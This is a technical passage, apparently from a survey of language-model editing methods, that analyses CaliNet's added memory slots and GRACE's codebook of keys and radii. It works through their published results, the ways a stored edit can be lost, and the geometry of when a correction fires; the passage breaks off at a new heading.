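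Each slot in the added layer has a key and a value, both as long as a query, so the layer has 2 × slots × width parameters. The width is 768 for T5-base and 1,024 for T5-large, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced both models.

| Model | Facts | Slots | Slots × 2 × width | Count that Dong and colleagues print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
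| T5-base | 100 | 64 | 98,304 | 0.1 million |
| T5-base | 1,000 | 256 | 393,216 | 0.5 million |
| T5-large | 100 | 64 | 131,072 | 0.5 million |
| T5-large | 1,000 | 256 | 524,288 | 1.0 million |

Only the first row agrees. The T5-large counts would be right for 256 and 512 slots, so perhaps the larger model had more slots than described. Either way, the layer is tiny. For 100 facts on T5-base, it has about 980 parameters per fact, compared with 1,537 for one T-Patcher patch on a model of the same width.

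### Training on paraphrases

A model trained only on "Obama was born in Hawaii" may learn only that sentence. Dong and colleagues therefore write each fact using more than five templates per relation from ParaRel, a dataset of paraphrases covering 38 relations. In each sentence they hide either the subject or the object. The training sentences for this fact include "Obama is native to ___" and "___ was born in Hawaii". The test sentences use other templates, such as "Obama, a ___-born person".

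CaliNet uses the same kind of loss as T-Patcher's task loss, averaged over the hidden words. This resembles T5's original training, in which the model filled in missing stretches of text. Training takes 5,000 steps for 100 facts and 50,000 steps for 1,000 facts, with 512 sentences per batch. Either way, this amounts to at least 25,000 sentences per fact, so training repeats the same few paraphrases thousands of times.

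CaliNet's loss has no term to limit the effect on unrelated text, so it has no equivalent of T-Patcher's memory losses. Dong and colleagues argue that freezing the original weights protects the model's other knowledge. But T-Patcher also freezes them, and without its memory losses the model still lost most of its accuracy on zsRE. CaliNet's slots are trained differently, so they may not do as much damage.

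### No threshold, and no slot for a single fact

CaliNet has no gate to detect whether an input concerns one of its facts. Because GELU is almost never exactly zero, every slot has some effect on every token the model generates.

The missing bias makes this worse. In the earlier T-Patcher example, a patch with key (1.2, 1.6) and bias −6 had a pre-activation of 4 on its own mistake, (3, 4). On another query, (2, 0), its pre-activation is 2.4 − 6 = −3.6, which GELU maps to almost zero. A CaliNet slot with the same key and no bias has pre-activations of 10 on the first query and 2.4 on the second, so it adds its value to the second at nearly a quarter of the strength, when it should add nothing. If all queries share some common component, the slot could learn to use it in place of a bias, but only if that helps to fill in the hidden words.

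T5's feed-forward layers use ReLU, while CaliNet's formula uses GELU. With ReLU, a slot would output exactly zero whenever its dot product with the query was negative. But without a bias, even a small positive dot product would activate it.

The slots also train together, so no slot belongs to one fact. There are fewer slots than facts, with 64 for 100 facts and 256 for 1,000. A developer can undo one T-Patcher edit by deleting its patches, but deleting a CaliNet slot may weaken several corrections and leave the unwanted one partly in place. Removing the entire layer restores the original model exactly but undoes every edit. To undo only one, the developer has to take that fact off the list and train the layer again.

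A closely related design gives some idea of how facts share slots. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, added 3,072 slots to the last decoder layer of T5-base and trained them on Wikipedia text with names and dates hidden. They looked at the five questions that most activated each of 100 randomly chosen keys. For 78 of the keys, at least two of the five questions had something recognisable in common. One key responded to questions about where Mark Zuckerberg, Albert Einstein and Barack Obama had studied. A slot like that responds to a type of question, so its value affects answers about many people.

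Dai and colleagues also tried changing one answer by hand. For each of 67 questions the model got wrong, they found the slot with the highest activation and moved its value away from the wrong answer's output vector and towards the right one's:

v ← v + λ(e_right − e_wrong)

With λ at 0.07, this corrected 98.5% of the answers and changed 2.7% of the answers to other questions. With λ at 0.09, it corrected all of them and changed 4.8%. So a single answer can be overwritten in a shared layer. But Dai and colleagues picked the other questions at random, so the side effects are probably larger for questions that use the same slot. For example, changing the answer to where Obama studied might also change the answer to where Einstein studied.

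### Results with 100 and 1,000 facts

Dong and colleagues compare CaliNet with continued pretraining, which trains all the model's weights on the same sentences. They regard the accuracy of continued pretraining as the upper limit for CaliNet's. The false rate is the share of test sentences with a contrastive score below 1. Exact match is the share where the model fills in exactly the right words. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the right tokens, so lower is better. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The last column gives the perplexity for sentences with randomly hidden words.

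| Model | Facts | Method | False rate | Exact match | General perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 100 | none | 48.10% | 0.63% | 89.21 |
| T5-base | 100 | CaliNet | 17.09% | 81.65% | 54.45 |
| T5-base | 100 | continued pretraining | 13.29% | 87.34% | 116.52 |
| T5-base | 1,000 | none | 51.34% | 0.94% | 60.64 |
| T5-base | 1,000 | CaliNet | 18.30% | 71.18% | 46.71 |
| T5-base | 1,000 | continued pretraining | 18.23% | 78.15% | 139.96 |
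| T5-large | 100 | none | 46.20% | 2.53% | 92.52 |
| T5-large | 100 | CaliNet | 15.19% | 81.65% | 44.21 |
| T5-large | 100 | continued pretraining | 14.56% | 87.97% | 477.24 |
| T5-large | 1,000 | none | 45.04% | 2.48% | 58.78 |
| T5-large | 1,000 | CaliNet | 20.84% | 70.84% | 43.04 |
| T5-large | 1,000 | continued pretraining | 17.16% | 78.22% | 154.52 |

CaliNet removes well over half of the apparent errors in three of the four cases and slightly over half in the fourth. Its exact match score is 6 to 7 points lower than that of continued pretraining, a small gap given that CaliNet trains at most about a million numbers and continued pretraining trains hundreds of millions. Accuracy drops as the list of facts gets longer, and it drops more steeply if the layer has too few slots.

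The test with 100 facts probably used only 158 sentences, because all its percentages are multiples of 1/158. On T5-base, 76 of those sentences would have scored below 1 before editing and 27 afterwards. On T5-large, the false rates of CaliNet and continued pretraining would differ by only one sentence.

In the first row, the unedited T5-base gets about half of the facts right by the contrastive score, yet it fills in the right words in only 0.63% of the sentences. The contrastive score only requires the right object to be likelier after a true relation than after a false one, even if a hundred other words are likelier than it. Exact match is much harder, partly because some test sentences hide the subject. The only accepted answer to "___ was native to Hawaii" is "Obama", and knowledge about Hawaii would not lead a model to that name in particular. The rise from 0.63% to 81.65% therefore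 includes a good deal of learning which names are on the list.

Hiding the subject may also have a drawback. Training on "___ was born in Hawaii" teaches the model to answer "Obama", although well over a million other people would fit. None of the tests checks whether the edited model connects Obama with Hawaii in sentences about someone else.

The exact-match score is still better evidence of generalisation than a test on the training sentences, because its templates are new to the model. But they closely resemble the training templates, as with "Obama is native to ___" in training and "___ was native to Hawaii" in the test. For a more realistic check, three people wrote 50 facts, each with one true sentence and three false ones, this time changing the object instead of the relation. CaliNet lowered the false rate on these facts by 35.61%. This is probably in percentage points, since Dong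 and colleagues' code page describes the fall from 48.10% to 17.09% as a reduction of 31.01%.

Dong and colleagues measured perplexity by hiding random words in their test data, which consists of sentences about the facts they had just corrected. On T5-large with 100 facts, continued pretraining raises perplexity from 92.52 to 477.24, while CaliNet lowers it to 44.21. CaliNet probably lowers the score because the sentences are about the corrected facts. On unrelated text, a method with no side effects would leave the score unchanged. The results do show that continued pretraining damages the model's ability to fill in ordinary gaps, even in sentences on familiar subjects, but they don't show how CaliNet affects questions about something else.

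Dai and colleagues tested their similar layer on other tasks, and its scores on summarisation and two translation tasks were identical to those of plain T5-base. However, they first fine-tuned all the weights on each task, which could have repaired any interference from the added slots. In a later comparison that tested locality directly, Yao and colleagues got poor results from CaliNet on the larger models GPT-J and T5-XL.

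### Question answering after the correction

People rarely use models to fill in blanks, so Dong and colleagues also checked whether correcting facts helps a model answer questions. They fine-tuned T5 on two sets of general-knowledge questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA, and noted which test questions it got wrong. Next they collected every T-REx fact that mentions something named in those questions, added CaliNet to the original T5, and trained it on these facts. Finally, they fine-tuned the corrected model on the questions as before. They scored answers by exact match.

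| Dataset | Method | Questions chosen for correction | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | none | 0.00% | 32.41% | 29.94% |
| WebQuestions | CaliNet | 10.77% | 31.65% | 30.06% |
| WebQuestions | continued pretraining | 8.46% | 32.72% | 30.88% |
| TriviaQA | none | 0.00% | 23.53% | 21.63% |
| TriviaQA | CaliNet | 6.78% | 23.02% | 21.70% |
| TriviaQA | continued pretraining | 6.91% | 22.35% | 21.09% |

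Dong and colleagues conclude that the model can use the corrected facts to answer questions and that its answers to other questions hardly get worse. The effect is very small when counted in questions. The WebQuestions percentages fit a test of 1,710 questions, the size of the split that Dai and colleagues used, with 130 chosen for correction. (The paper gives 81 as the number chosen, but 10.77% of 81 isn't close to a whole number.) If those counts are right, CaliNet gained 14 right answers among the chosen questions and lost 12 among the rest, a net gain of two. Continued pretraining had a net gain of 16. On TriviaQA, CaliNet gained about 55 right answers and lost about 47, out of some 10,000 questions.

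Even the gains are hard to attribute to the corrections. Dong and colleagues chose questions that T5 had answered wrongly, so its starting score of zero doesn't measure what it knows. If they had fine-tuned the same uncorrected model again with a different random seed, it would have got some of these questions right and missed some others that it got right the first time, much as happened here. They don't report such a run. On the other hand, a T-REx fact can mention something in a question without containing the answer, so CaliNet may never have trained on the facts that many of the questions needed. The test doesn't show whether the layer failed to transfer what it had learned or hadn't learned the relevant facts.

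### What the slots contain

Dong and colleagues also looked at what the trained values do to the output. Like Geva and colleagues, they turned each value v into a ranking of tokens, here with E, the matrix that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary:

p = softmax(Ev)

They did this for 100 values from CaliNet and 100 from each original feed-forward layer of the decoder, and read each value's top 30 tokens. They sorted a value into a category such as person, place, organisation or date if at least four of its tokens belonged together. Nearly 80% of CaliNet's values had a recognisable concept, a larger share than in the original layers. Dai and colleagues got a similar result for their layer, where the top token named a specific entity for 85 of 100 values.

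Four tokens out of 30 is a lenient standard, and the result is unsurprising for slots that sit just before the output and are trained only to produce names and descriptions. It is also little evidence of where a fact is stored, because a value that favours place names could help with hundreds of facts about places. The link to a particular subject would depend on which combination of slots is active.

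Two examples show the combined effect of the slots. For "Alice Hollister is a ___ by profession", the top tokens in the last decoder layer of the uncorrected model include "lawyer", "writer" and "nurse". With CaliNet, they are "film", "Film", "films", "filmmaker" and "movie", and the right answer is "film actress". For the language of the work *Le Matin*, CaliNet changes the top token from "English" to "francophone", which is correct, and the second is "French". Dong and colleagues take the related words as a sign that CaliNet has learned more than the surface form of a sentence. The words could equally be a sign that it pushes the output towards a whole subject area, since the fifth word listed for *Le Matin* is "theatre" rather than a language.

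## GRACE: a codebook of stored activations and replacements

CaliNet can't detect whether an input concerns one of its facts, and T-Patcher trains its patches to recognize relevant inputs using thousands of stored queries. GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) recognizes them without training. It stores the query of a mistake as a key and applies the correction to any later input whose query lies close enough to that key. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed it for a company that finds its model's errors one at a time and has only the input and the right answer for each.

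### One forward pass

The editor chooses one layer of the model, freezes it along with everything else, and attaches a codebook to it. Each entry in the codebook has a key, a value, a deferral radius and a label, which is the wanted output. Once the codebook has entries, the model processes every input like this:

1. Run the layers below the chosen one as usual, which gives the query q.
2. Compute the distance from q to every key k, d(q, k) = √Σⱼ(qⱼ − kⱼ)², and find the nearest key.
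3. If that distance is smaller than the nearest key's radius, use the key's value as the layer's output.
4. Otherwise, use the layer's normal output.
5. Run the remaining layers as usual.

GRACE checks whether a query falls within the radius of the nearest key only. Suppose a query is 0.3 away from a key with a radius of 0.2, and 0.4 away from another key with a radius of 1.0. GRACE leaves the layer's output unchanged, although the query is well inside the larger radius.

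Using distance avoids a problem with the dot product. In the earlier T-Patcher example, the query (6, 8) activated a patch more strongly than the patch's own mistake, (3, 4). The two are 5 apart, so a GRACE key at (3, 4) with a radius of 0.5 would not apply to the query. GRACE is also all-or-nothing. The same key would give a query 0.49 away the same value as its own mistake, whereas a patch adds more or less of its value depending on its activation.

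The "layer" here is a single weight matrix. For T5 and BERT, Hartvigsen and colleagues chose the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, so the query is the vector of neuron activations and the value replaces the feed-forward layer's output. The transformer block then adds the value to the vector that bypassed the layer, as usual, so part of the original signal survives. In their T5 model, a key has 1,024 numbers and a value has 512. For GPT2-XL, they chose the first matrix, so the value sets the input to every neuron's activation function.

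A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so GRACE also needs a rule for which token supplies the query and which tokens receive the value. The query comes from the last token of the input. In a model like GPT-2, the vector at the question mark of "Who is the Pope?" can contain information about the whole question, because earlier attention layers have copied it there from the other tokens.

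For classification, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value at every token. BERT's classifier reads the marker token at the front, and the edited layer is in the second-to-last block, so a value placed only at the end could reach the marker through only one attention layer. For generation, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt. As the model writes its answer, each new token can attend to that token in the blocks above the edited layer. T-Patcher trains a separate patch for each wrong token, whereas GRACE uses one vector to steer the entire answer.

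### Training a value

A new key needs no training because it is a copy of the query. The value starts as random numbers between 0 and 1. The editor runs the input through the model with the value in place and adjusts only the value to reduce the same kind of loss as T-Patcher's task loss. Hartvigsen and colleagues take 100 steps with the Adam optimiser, stopping early in the question-answering and classification tests if the output is already right. Their learning rate is 1.0, a hundred times T-Patcher's initial rate. They found that they needed this high rate because a value can influence the output only by replacing tokens at one layer. At this rate, Adam's first step changes each number by about 1, the full width of its starting range.

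T-Patcher needs its 40,000 stored queries because training changes the patch's key and bias, which could otherwise make it activate on almost any input. In GRACE, the key and radius decide where the value applies, and training the value doesn't change them. The value might badly damage the output for other inputs, but GRACE never applies it to them, so one mistake and its correct answer are enough to train it.

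The difficulty remains because someone still has to set the radius before knowing how far away the rephrasings and unrelated questions will be. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest tuning it on outside data, but then the method needs some of the data it was supposed to do without.

### Adding, expanding and splitting

Each new mistake may land near an existing key. Let d be the distance from the mistake's query to the nearest key, ε that key's current radius, and ε₀ the initial radius for new keys. The update has three cases:

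- **Add.** If the codebook is empty or d > ε + ε₀, the editor adds an entry with radius ε₀ and trains its value.
- **Expand.** If d ≤ ε + ε₀ and the nearest key already has the wanted output, the editor adds nothing and raises that key's radius to ε + ε₀.
- **Split.** If d ≤ ε + ε₀ and the nearest key has a different output, the editor adds an entry, trains its value, and sets both radii to d/2.

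In a demonstration, Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a small classifier on two-dimensional data and then flipped the labels of a local group of points. A single key corrected the classifier's predictions for that group and barely affected its predictions for the other points.

A split is meant to shrink the old key's radius, but the formula can also enlarge it. Suppose an earlier split cut a key's radius to 0.1, and a conflicting edit arrives 0.55 away with ε₀ at 0.5. The old key's radius rises to 0.275. An input 0.2 from the old key, on the side away from the new edit, used to go through the layer unchanged but now gets the old key's value.

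How much the initial radius covers depends on the distance measure. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses GRACE with an initial radius of 1.0 and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. That radius covers every query less than 90 degrees away from the key. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so after the first edit d can't exceed ε + ε₀ = 2. If the study follows the original update rule, its second edit must expand or split the first key, even if the two edits are unrelated.

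### How an edit can be lost

The update can undo an earlier edit without changing any stored value. For example, suppose queries are single numbers on a line and the initial radius is 0.5.

The first edit is "Who is the Pope?", with the answer "Leo XIV". Its query is at 0, so the editor adds key A there with a radius of 0.5. Next, a user asks "Who's the pope right now?", whose query is at 0.8. That is outside A's radius, so the model still answers "Francis" and the editor has to correct it. Since 0.8 is less than 0.5 + 0.5 and the correct answer is again "Leo XIV", the editor expands A's radius to 1.0.

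The third mistake, at 1.2, is on the question "Who was pope in 2012?" The model also answers this with "Francis", but the right answer is Benedict XVI. Although the distance to A is 1.2, less than 1.0 + 0.5, the right answers differ, so the editor adds key B at 1.2 and sets both radii to 0.6.

| After the edit at | Radius of A, at 0 | Radius of B, at 1.2 | Answer to "Who's the pope right now?", at 0.8 |
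|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none yet | Francis |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | none yet | Leo XIV |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Benedict XVI |

The query at 0.8 is 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B, so it gets B's answer. The second edit is lost, and the new answer is more out of date than the original mistake.

An edit can also be lost when a radius shrinks. If the conflicting edit had been at −1.2 instead of 1.2, A would still be the nearest key to 0.8. But A's radius would have dropped to 0.6, so the model would have gone back to answering "Francis".

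In both cases, the lost edit had no key of its own. An edit with its own key is safe from this, because its query is at distance zero from the key and a later split normally leaves the radius above zero. Expanding a radius therefore avoids adding an entry but leaves the absorbed edit less secure. Hartvigsen and colleagues also describe expansion as enlarging the radius to include the new query, which could mean stopping at 0.8 instead of 1.0. With a radius of 0.8, the edit would still be lost in both versions of the example.

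Such losses are common in practice. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) counted them in MELO, a later method that manages its keys and radii much as GRACE does. After 50 edits, MELO's codebook had 269 entries because it held several phrasings of each edit. The method had reduced the radius of 21 entries and forgotten 24. After 300 edits, the codebook had 1,554 entries, and the method had reduced the radius of 268 and forgotten 301.

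*HoReN* (2026), a newer codebook method, resolves a conflict by adding a new entry and leaving the old one unchanged. That should prevent losses from a shrinking radius, but probably not the loss in the table, which happens because the new key is nearer.

### Results on three tasks

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three models, each with a different kind of mistake.

The question-answering model was a 60-million-parameter T5 trained on Natural Questions. The edits were 200 zsRE questions in five wordings each, which makes 1,000.

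The second model, BERT, sorted US Supreme Court documents into 11 topics. It learned from cases dated 1946 to 1982, and the edits came from 931 cases dated 1991 to 2009. Categories for these cases have changed over time, and Hartvigsen and colleagues exaggerated the change by relabelling part of the training data. For example, they moved union cases into "Economic Activity", so the model later had to learn "Unions" as a separate topic.

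The third task used 238 short biographies containing many false statements, all written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. For each of 1,392 inaccurate sentences, the edit was to make GPT2-XL produce the sentence at the same position in the person's Wikipedia entry. The prompt was the biography up to the inaccurate sentence.

In the table, "test" is the score on the model's original test data after all the edits, and "edits" is the score on the edited data. These are plain scores, unlike the ratios in T-Patcher's results. The question-answering scores are F1 and the court scores are accuracy, so higher is better for both. The biography scores are perplexity, so lower is better. The third biography score is for sentences that were already accurate.

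| Editor | Questions, T5 (test / edits) | Court topics, BERT (test / edits) | Biographies, GPT2-XL (test / edits / accurate sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 15.98 / 132.7 / 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 1,449.3 / 28.14 / 107.76 |
| Fine-tuning with periodic retraining | 0.27 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.83 | 2,394.3 / 35.34 / 195.82 |
| MEND | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.27 | 1,369.8 / 1,754.9 / 2,902.5 |
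| Defer | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 8,183.7 / 133.3 / 10.04 |
| ROME | not tested | not tested | 30.28 / 103.82 / 14.02 |
| Soft-attention memory | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 25.47 / 79.30 / 10.07 |
| GRACE | 0.69 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 15.84 / 7.14 / 10.00 |

GRACE has the best balance between retaining edits and preserving the model's original performance on all three tasks. On the question-answering task, it retains nearly all the edits and loses only 0.03 on the original test.

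*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also reports these figures, but mistakenly swaps GRACE's two retention scores. As a result, GRACE seems to forget many of its edits on zsRE and leave performance on the original test nearly unchanged.

The comparison with MEND and Defer is less informative. MEND had no example edits to train on beforehand and no text like the model's training data, so it trained on the edits as they arrived. Defer is a simplified version of SERAC, with two one-layer networks that determine when to intervene and what to substitute. Its scores on the questions are identical to the unedited model's, so it may never have intervened. The results are a fair guide for a company that has only a stream of corrections, but they don't show how well MEND and SERAC work with the data they were designed to use.

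GRACE's court result is weaker than its lead suggests, because accuracy on the original test fell from 0.99 to 0.81. The model's weights are frozen, so the whole drop must come from keys that match test cases from 1982 to 1991 and give them the wrong topic.

On the biographies, GRACE reduced perplexity on the corrected sentences from 132.7 to 7.14 and left it almost unchanged on ordinary web text. This is a large improvement, but the model still may not write the corrected sentences. Perplexity measures how likely each token is given the correct tokens before it. At a perplexity of 7.14, the exact wording of a 20-token sentence has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷. The model may write something similar, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the facts in it are right.

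### One value, one output

The number of keys that GRACE needed differs greatly between the tasks:

| Task | Edits | Keys | Edits per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 137 | 7.30 |
| Court topics | 381 | 252 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 1,392 | 1,341 | 1.04 |

A value encodes one output, so only edits with the same target output can share a key, and the codebook needs at least as many keys as there are different outputs. On zsRE, the five wordings of a question have the same answer, and some questions share an answer with others, so 137 keys can cover 200 questions. The target sentences in the biography edits are practically all different, so nearly every edit needs its own key. It is puzzling that 51 edits didn't add one, since Hartvigsen and colleagues describe every label as unique.

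Inputs can share a key only if they have the same output and their queries are close together. With 11 court topics, 11 keys could in theory have been enough, but GRACE needed 252. Two long documents on the same topic can be about very different disputes.

The figure of 7.30 edits per key is less impressive than it looks. Every method in the comparison made exactly 1,000 zsRE edits, so the editor probably treated every question as an edit, even one that an earlier correction already covered. If each key had covered one question and all its wordings, the figure would have been 5. Rizwan and colleagues needed 658 entries for 1,000 zsRE edits, and 1,682 entries for 300 edits on CounterFact, where fewer edits share an answer.

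### Soft attention instead of a lookup

To find out whether the lookup itself was important, Hartvigsen and colleagues replaced the codebook with a softer version, called Memory. It has a matrix M of 50 stored vectors and a small network g that turns the query into 50 weights which add up to 1. The layer's output becomes

output = g(q)M

This is a weighted mixture of all 50 vectors. It replaces the layer's normal output for every input, because there is no radius beyond which the original layer is used. Each new edit also trains the same matrix and network, so it can alter the mixture that earlier edits rely on. CaliNet's slots are similarly shared, but they train together on a complete list of facts and add to the layer's output rather than replacing it.

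Memory did very badly on the first two tasks. After editing, it scored 0.25 on the original questions, compared with 0.69 for GRACE, and it classified only about a fifth of the court documents correctly. On the biographies, it did better on ordinary text than fine-tuning did, but its perplexity on the corrected sentences was still high, at 79.30.

The comparison is good evidence against a continually trained mixture that is always on. It doesn't isolate the effect of choosing one value instead of blending several, because Memory also has a fixed number of vectors, a trained trigger and no radius. A soft mixture that didn't act on distant queries might have done much better.

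### The radius, the layer, the token and the starting value

Hartvigsen and colleagues repeated the 1,000-edit test on T5 with four initial radii from 0.1 to 3.0, two encoder blocks, three choices of which tokens to replace, and two ways to initialize a value.

The radius had the clearest effect. At 0.1, the edits worked, the model retained them, and its score on the original questions stayed high, but the codebook grew to as many as 600 keys. With larger radii, the codebook often needed only about 200 keys, roughly one for each question, but both retention scores fell. The 600 keys suggest that rephrasings can be far apart, because with an initial radius of 0.1, the editor adds a key for a rephrasing only if it is more than 0.2 from the nearest existing key or conflicts with it. The same trade-off appeared when the test was extended to thousands of edits.

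Edits in block 2 usually worked, but block 7, the last in the encoder, was far harder to edit. The paper places the main zsRE edits in block 7 in one appendix and in block 4 in another. Block 4 seems more likely, given how well those edits worked. In GPT2-XL, edits became less reliable in layers above the chosen one, the 36th of 48, perhaps because too few layers remained to turn one replaced vector into a complete sentence.

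In block 2, replacing only the last input token worked best on the original test questions and no worse on the edits, which makes sense because it changes the least. In block 7, replacing more tokens gave better results, but so many edits failed there that it's hard to draw a conclusion.

A value can start "cold", as random numbers, or "warm", as the layer's normal output for that input. The choice made almost no difference in block 2. In block 7, the cold start corrected more mistakes at the time of the edit but was worse overall.

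The failures in block 7 show that having a key doesn't guarantee a correction. If the value is still wrong after training, the same question will match its key, and the model will use that value and give a wrong answer again. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest training for longer or using a better optimisation method.

### Inspecting and removing an edit

The codebook is separate from the model, so a developer can look through it. Each entry's label shows what the entry should produce. The key is a vector, so the developer has to run questions through the model and record which key each one matches to find out which inputs trigger an entry.

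Hartvigsen and colleagues did this for T5. One key corrected five wordings of a question about the war in which Carlos W. Colby fought, all with the answer "American Civil War". Another corrected five questions about the Queen Victoria Building with the name of its architect, "George McRae". One of those five, "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?", has a different meaning, but zsRE lists it as a rephrasing, so the architect's name is scored as a correct answer.

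They also tested T5 on wordings that they hadn't used as edits. With an initial radius of 0.1, 60% of these eventually fell within some key's radius, and most of those got the right answer. So in T5, a value trained on one wording usually works for another, and most rephrasings that fail do so because they fall outside the key's radius. Larger radii matched more of the held-out wordings, but a single key then matched more of them than one question had, so it must have been matching other questions too. Missed rephrasings are a much bigger problem on larger models. On Llama-2-7B, Rizwan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of rephrased CounterFact prompts got the edited answer.

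The developer removes an edit by deleting its entry. Deleting the whole codebook restores the original model exactly. EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for model editing, added rollback for GRACE in March 2024. It doesn't support T-Patcher or CaliNet.

Deleting one entry doesn't always undo exactly one edit. The entry may have absorbed other edits, which disappear with it. A split also shrinks the neighbouring key's radius, and deleting the new entry doesn't restore it. In the pope example, deleting key B removes the answer "Benedict XVI", but A's radius is still 0.6. "Who's the pope right now?" falls outside that radius, so the model answers "Francis". To recover the lost edit, the developer has to restore A's old radius from a log or rebuild the codebook from the remaining edits.

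GRACE could already roll back edits in a controlled way in the simple case, and Hartvigsen and colleagues had pointed out that its edits are easy to undo. Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe their method, SoLA, as the first to allow controlled rollback. SoLA's advantage over GRACE is that it never changes a key after storing it and uses one fixed distance threshold for all keys, so deleting one key doesn't leave other keys with altered radii.

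Undoing one edit is much harder when the edits are in the model's weights. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do it in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* using only the edited model, without the original weights or a full list of edits. They break the edited matrix into components and train gates to shrink those associated with the unwanted edit. In one test on GPT2-XL edited with ROME, only 74% of the predictions for the edits they wanted to keep stayed the same. A developer who has saved the original weights could instead start again from those and make only the wanted edits.

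## What decides whether a correction fires

All three methods leave the original weights unchanged, so an added part can help or harm only on the queries it responds to. These may include rephrasings of the question it was meant to correct, as well as unrelated questions whose answers it may disturb.

### Three shapes of region

A T-Patcher patch with key k responds to a query q when q·k + b is above zero. The boundary is flat and at right angles to the key, so for queries of two numbers it is a straight line. The patch responds to every query on one side of the boundary, a region called a half-space, and its response grows steadily with distance from the boundary.

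A CaliNet slot also has a flat boundary, but it has no bias, so the boundary passes through the origin and the slot responds to about half of all directions. If the keys of 64 slots point in unrelated directions, a typical query activates about 32 of them, and their relative strengths vary from query to query.

GRACE applies a key's value in full if the query is closer to the key than the deferral radius, and not at all otherwise.

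The table compares the three methods on queries that are vectors of two numbers. The mistake's query is (3, 4). The T-Patcher patch has the key (1.2, 1.6) and bias −6 from the earlier example. The GRACE key is (3, 4), with a radius of 0.5. The CaliNet layer has two slots, with keys (1.2, 1.6) and (1, −1). The numbers for T-Patcher and CaliNet are activations after GELU.

| Query | Distance from the mistake | T-Patcher | CaliNet, slots 1 and 2 | GRACE |
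|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the mistake | 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 and −0.2 | fires |
| (3, 4.3) | 0.3 | 4.5 | 10.5 and −0.1 | fires |
| (2.4, 3.2) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 and −0.2 | off |
| (2, 0) | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 and 2.0 | off |
| (7, 1) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 and 6.0 | off |
| (6, 8) | 5.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 and 0.0 | off |
| (4, −3) | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 and 7.0 | off |

At the query (6, 8), which lies far out in the key's direction, the patch adds its value three and a half times as strongly as it does for the mistake it corrects, while GRACE does nothing. At (7, 1), the patch responds exactly as it does to the mistake, because the two queries differ only at right angles to the key, which doesn't change the dot product. A BERT-base query has 768 numbers, so it can move in 767 independent directions without changing the patch's response.

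CaliNet adds something in every row. At (4, −3) the first slot is inactive, but the second is strongly active. Training can set the values so that they add up to the right output for the listed facts, but nothing controls what they add up to for other inputs.

### When a ball and a half-space are the same

The difference between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is only one of length. If every query and key has length 1, the ball and the half-space turn out to be the same region. The squared distance between a query x and a key k is

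|x − k|² = |x|² + |k|² − 2x·k = 2 − 2x·k

When the query x and key k both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2x·k. A radius of 0.5 requires this to be below 0.25, which means x·k > 0.875. A neuron with key k and bias −0.875 switches on for exactly the same queries, all those within about 29 degrees of the key. Its response still varies in strength, but it peaks at the key itself, because no other query of length 1 has as large a dot product with the key. In the table, scaling everything to length 1 would make (6, 8) and (2.4, 3.2) identical to the mistake, and GRACE would fire on both.

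T-Patcher's queries already have similar lengths, because BERT and BART normalise each vector to the same length just before the feed-forward layer, then stretch and shift it by learned amounts. The patch's half-space therefore cuts a cap off a stretched sphere, and a query twice as long as the mistake's is unlikely to occur. The example probably overstates how badly T-Patcher handles distant queries.

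Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, use the same identity to argue that GRACE is a variant of a method that detects mistakes with single neurons. Whether the argument holds for GRACE as published depends on the model. It nearly holds for the GPT2-XL keys that Hartvigsen and colleagues used, because those come straight from normalisation. But their T5 and BERT keys are neuron activations from inside the feed-forward layer, and these vectors vary in length from prompt to prompt.

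With varying lengths, the condition for being inside the ball becomes

x·k > (|x|² + |k|² − r²) / 2

The threshold now depends on the query's length. A query whose length differs from the key's by the radius r or more is outside the ball, whatever its direction. For example, a key at (3, 4) has length 5. If r is 0.5, a query in the same direction but 10% longer is exactly 0.5 away, so it is outside the ball.

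*HoReN* gives evidence that GRACE misses some rephrasings because it compares unnormalised activations. In a test with 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3.1 8B, a codebook that compared unnormalised activations from inside the feed-forward layer gave the edited answer for 7% of rephrasings. Comparing only their directions raised this to 33%, with locality still at 0.99 or above. Part of the gain may come from a larger matching region, because the test used the same numerical threshold for both measures and that number covers a different region under each. The other two thirds of the rephrasings still missed because their directions differed too much from the key's.

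Thresholds for directions are no easier to choose. HoReN's tuned cosine thresholds (the cosine is the dot product after scaling to length 1) are 0.80 to 0.85 for Llama 3 models but only 0.55 to 0.60 for Qwen 2.5, equivalent to radii of roughly 0.6 and 0.9. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* uses a 90-degree region around each GRACE key. This region is a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, like that of a CaliNet slot with ReLU, although GRACE still applies only the nearest key's value.

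### A limit on false activations

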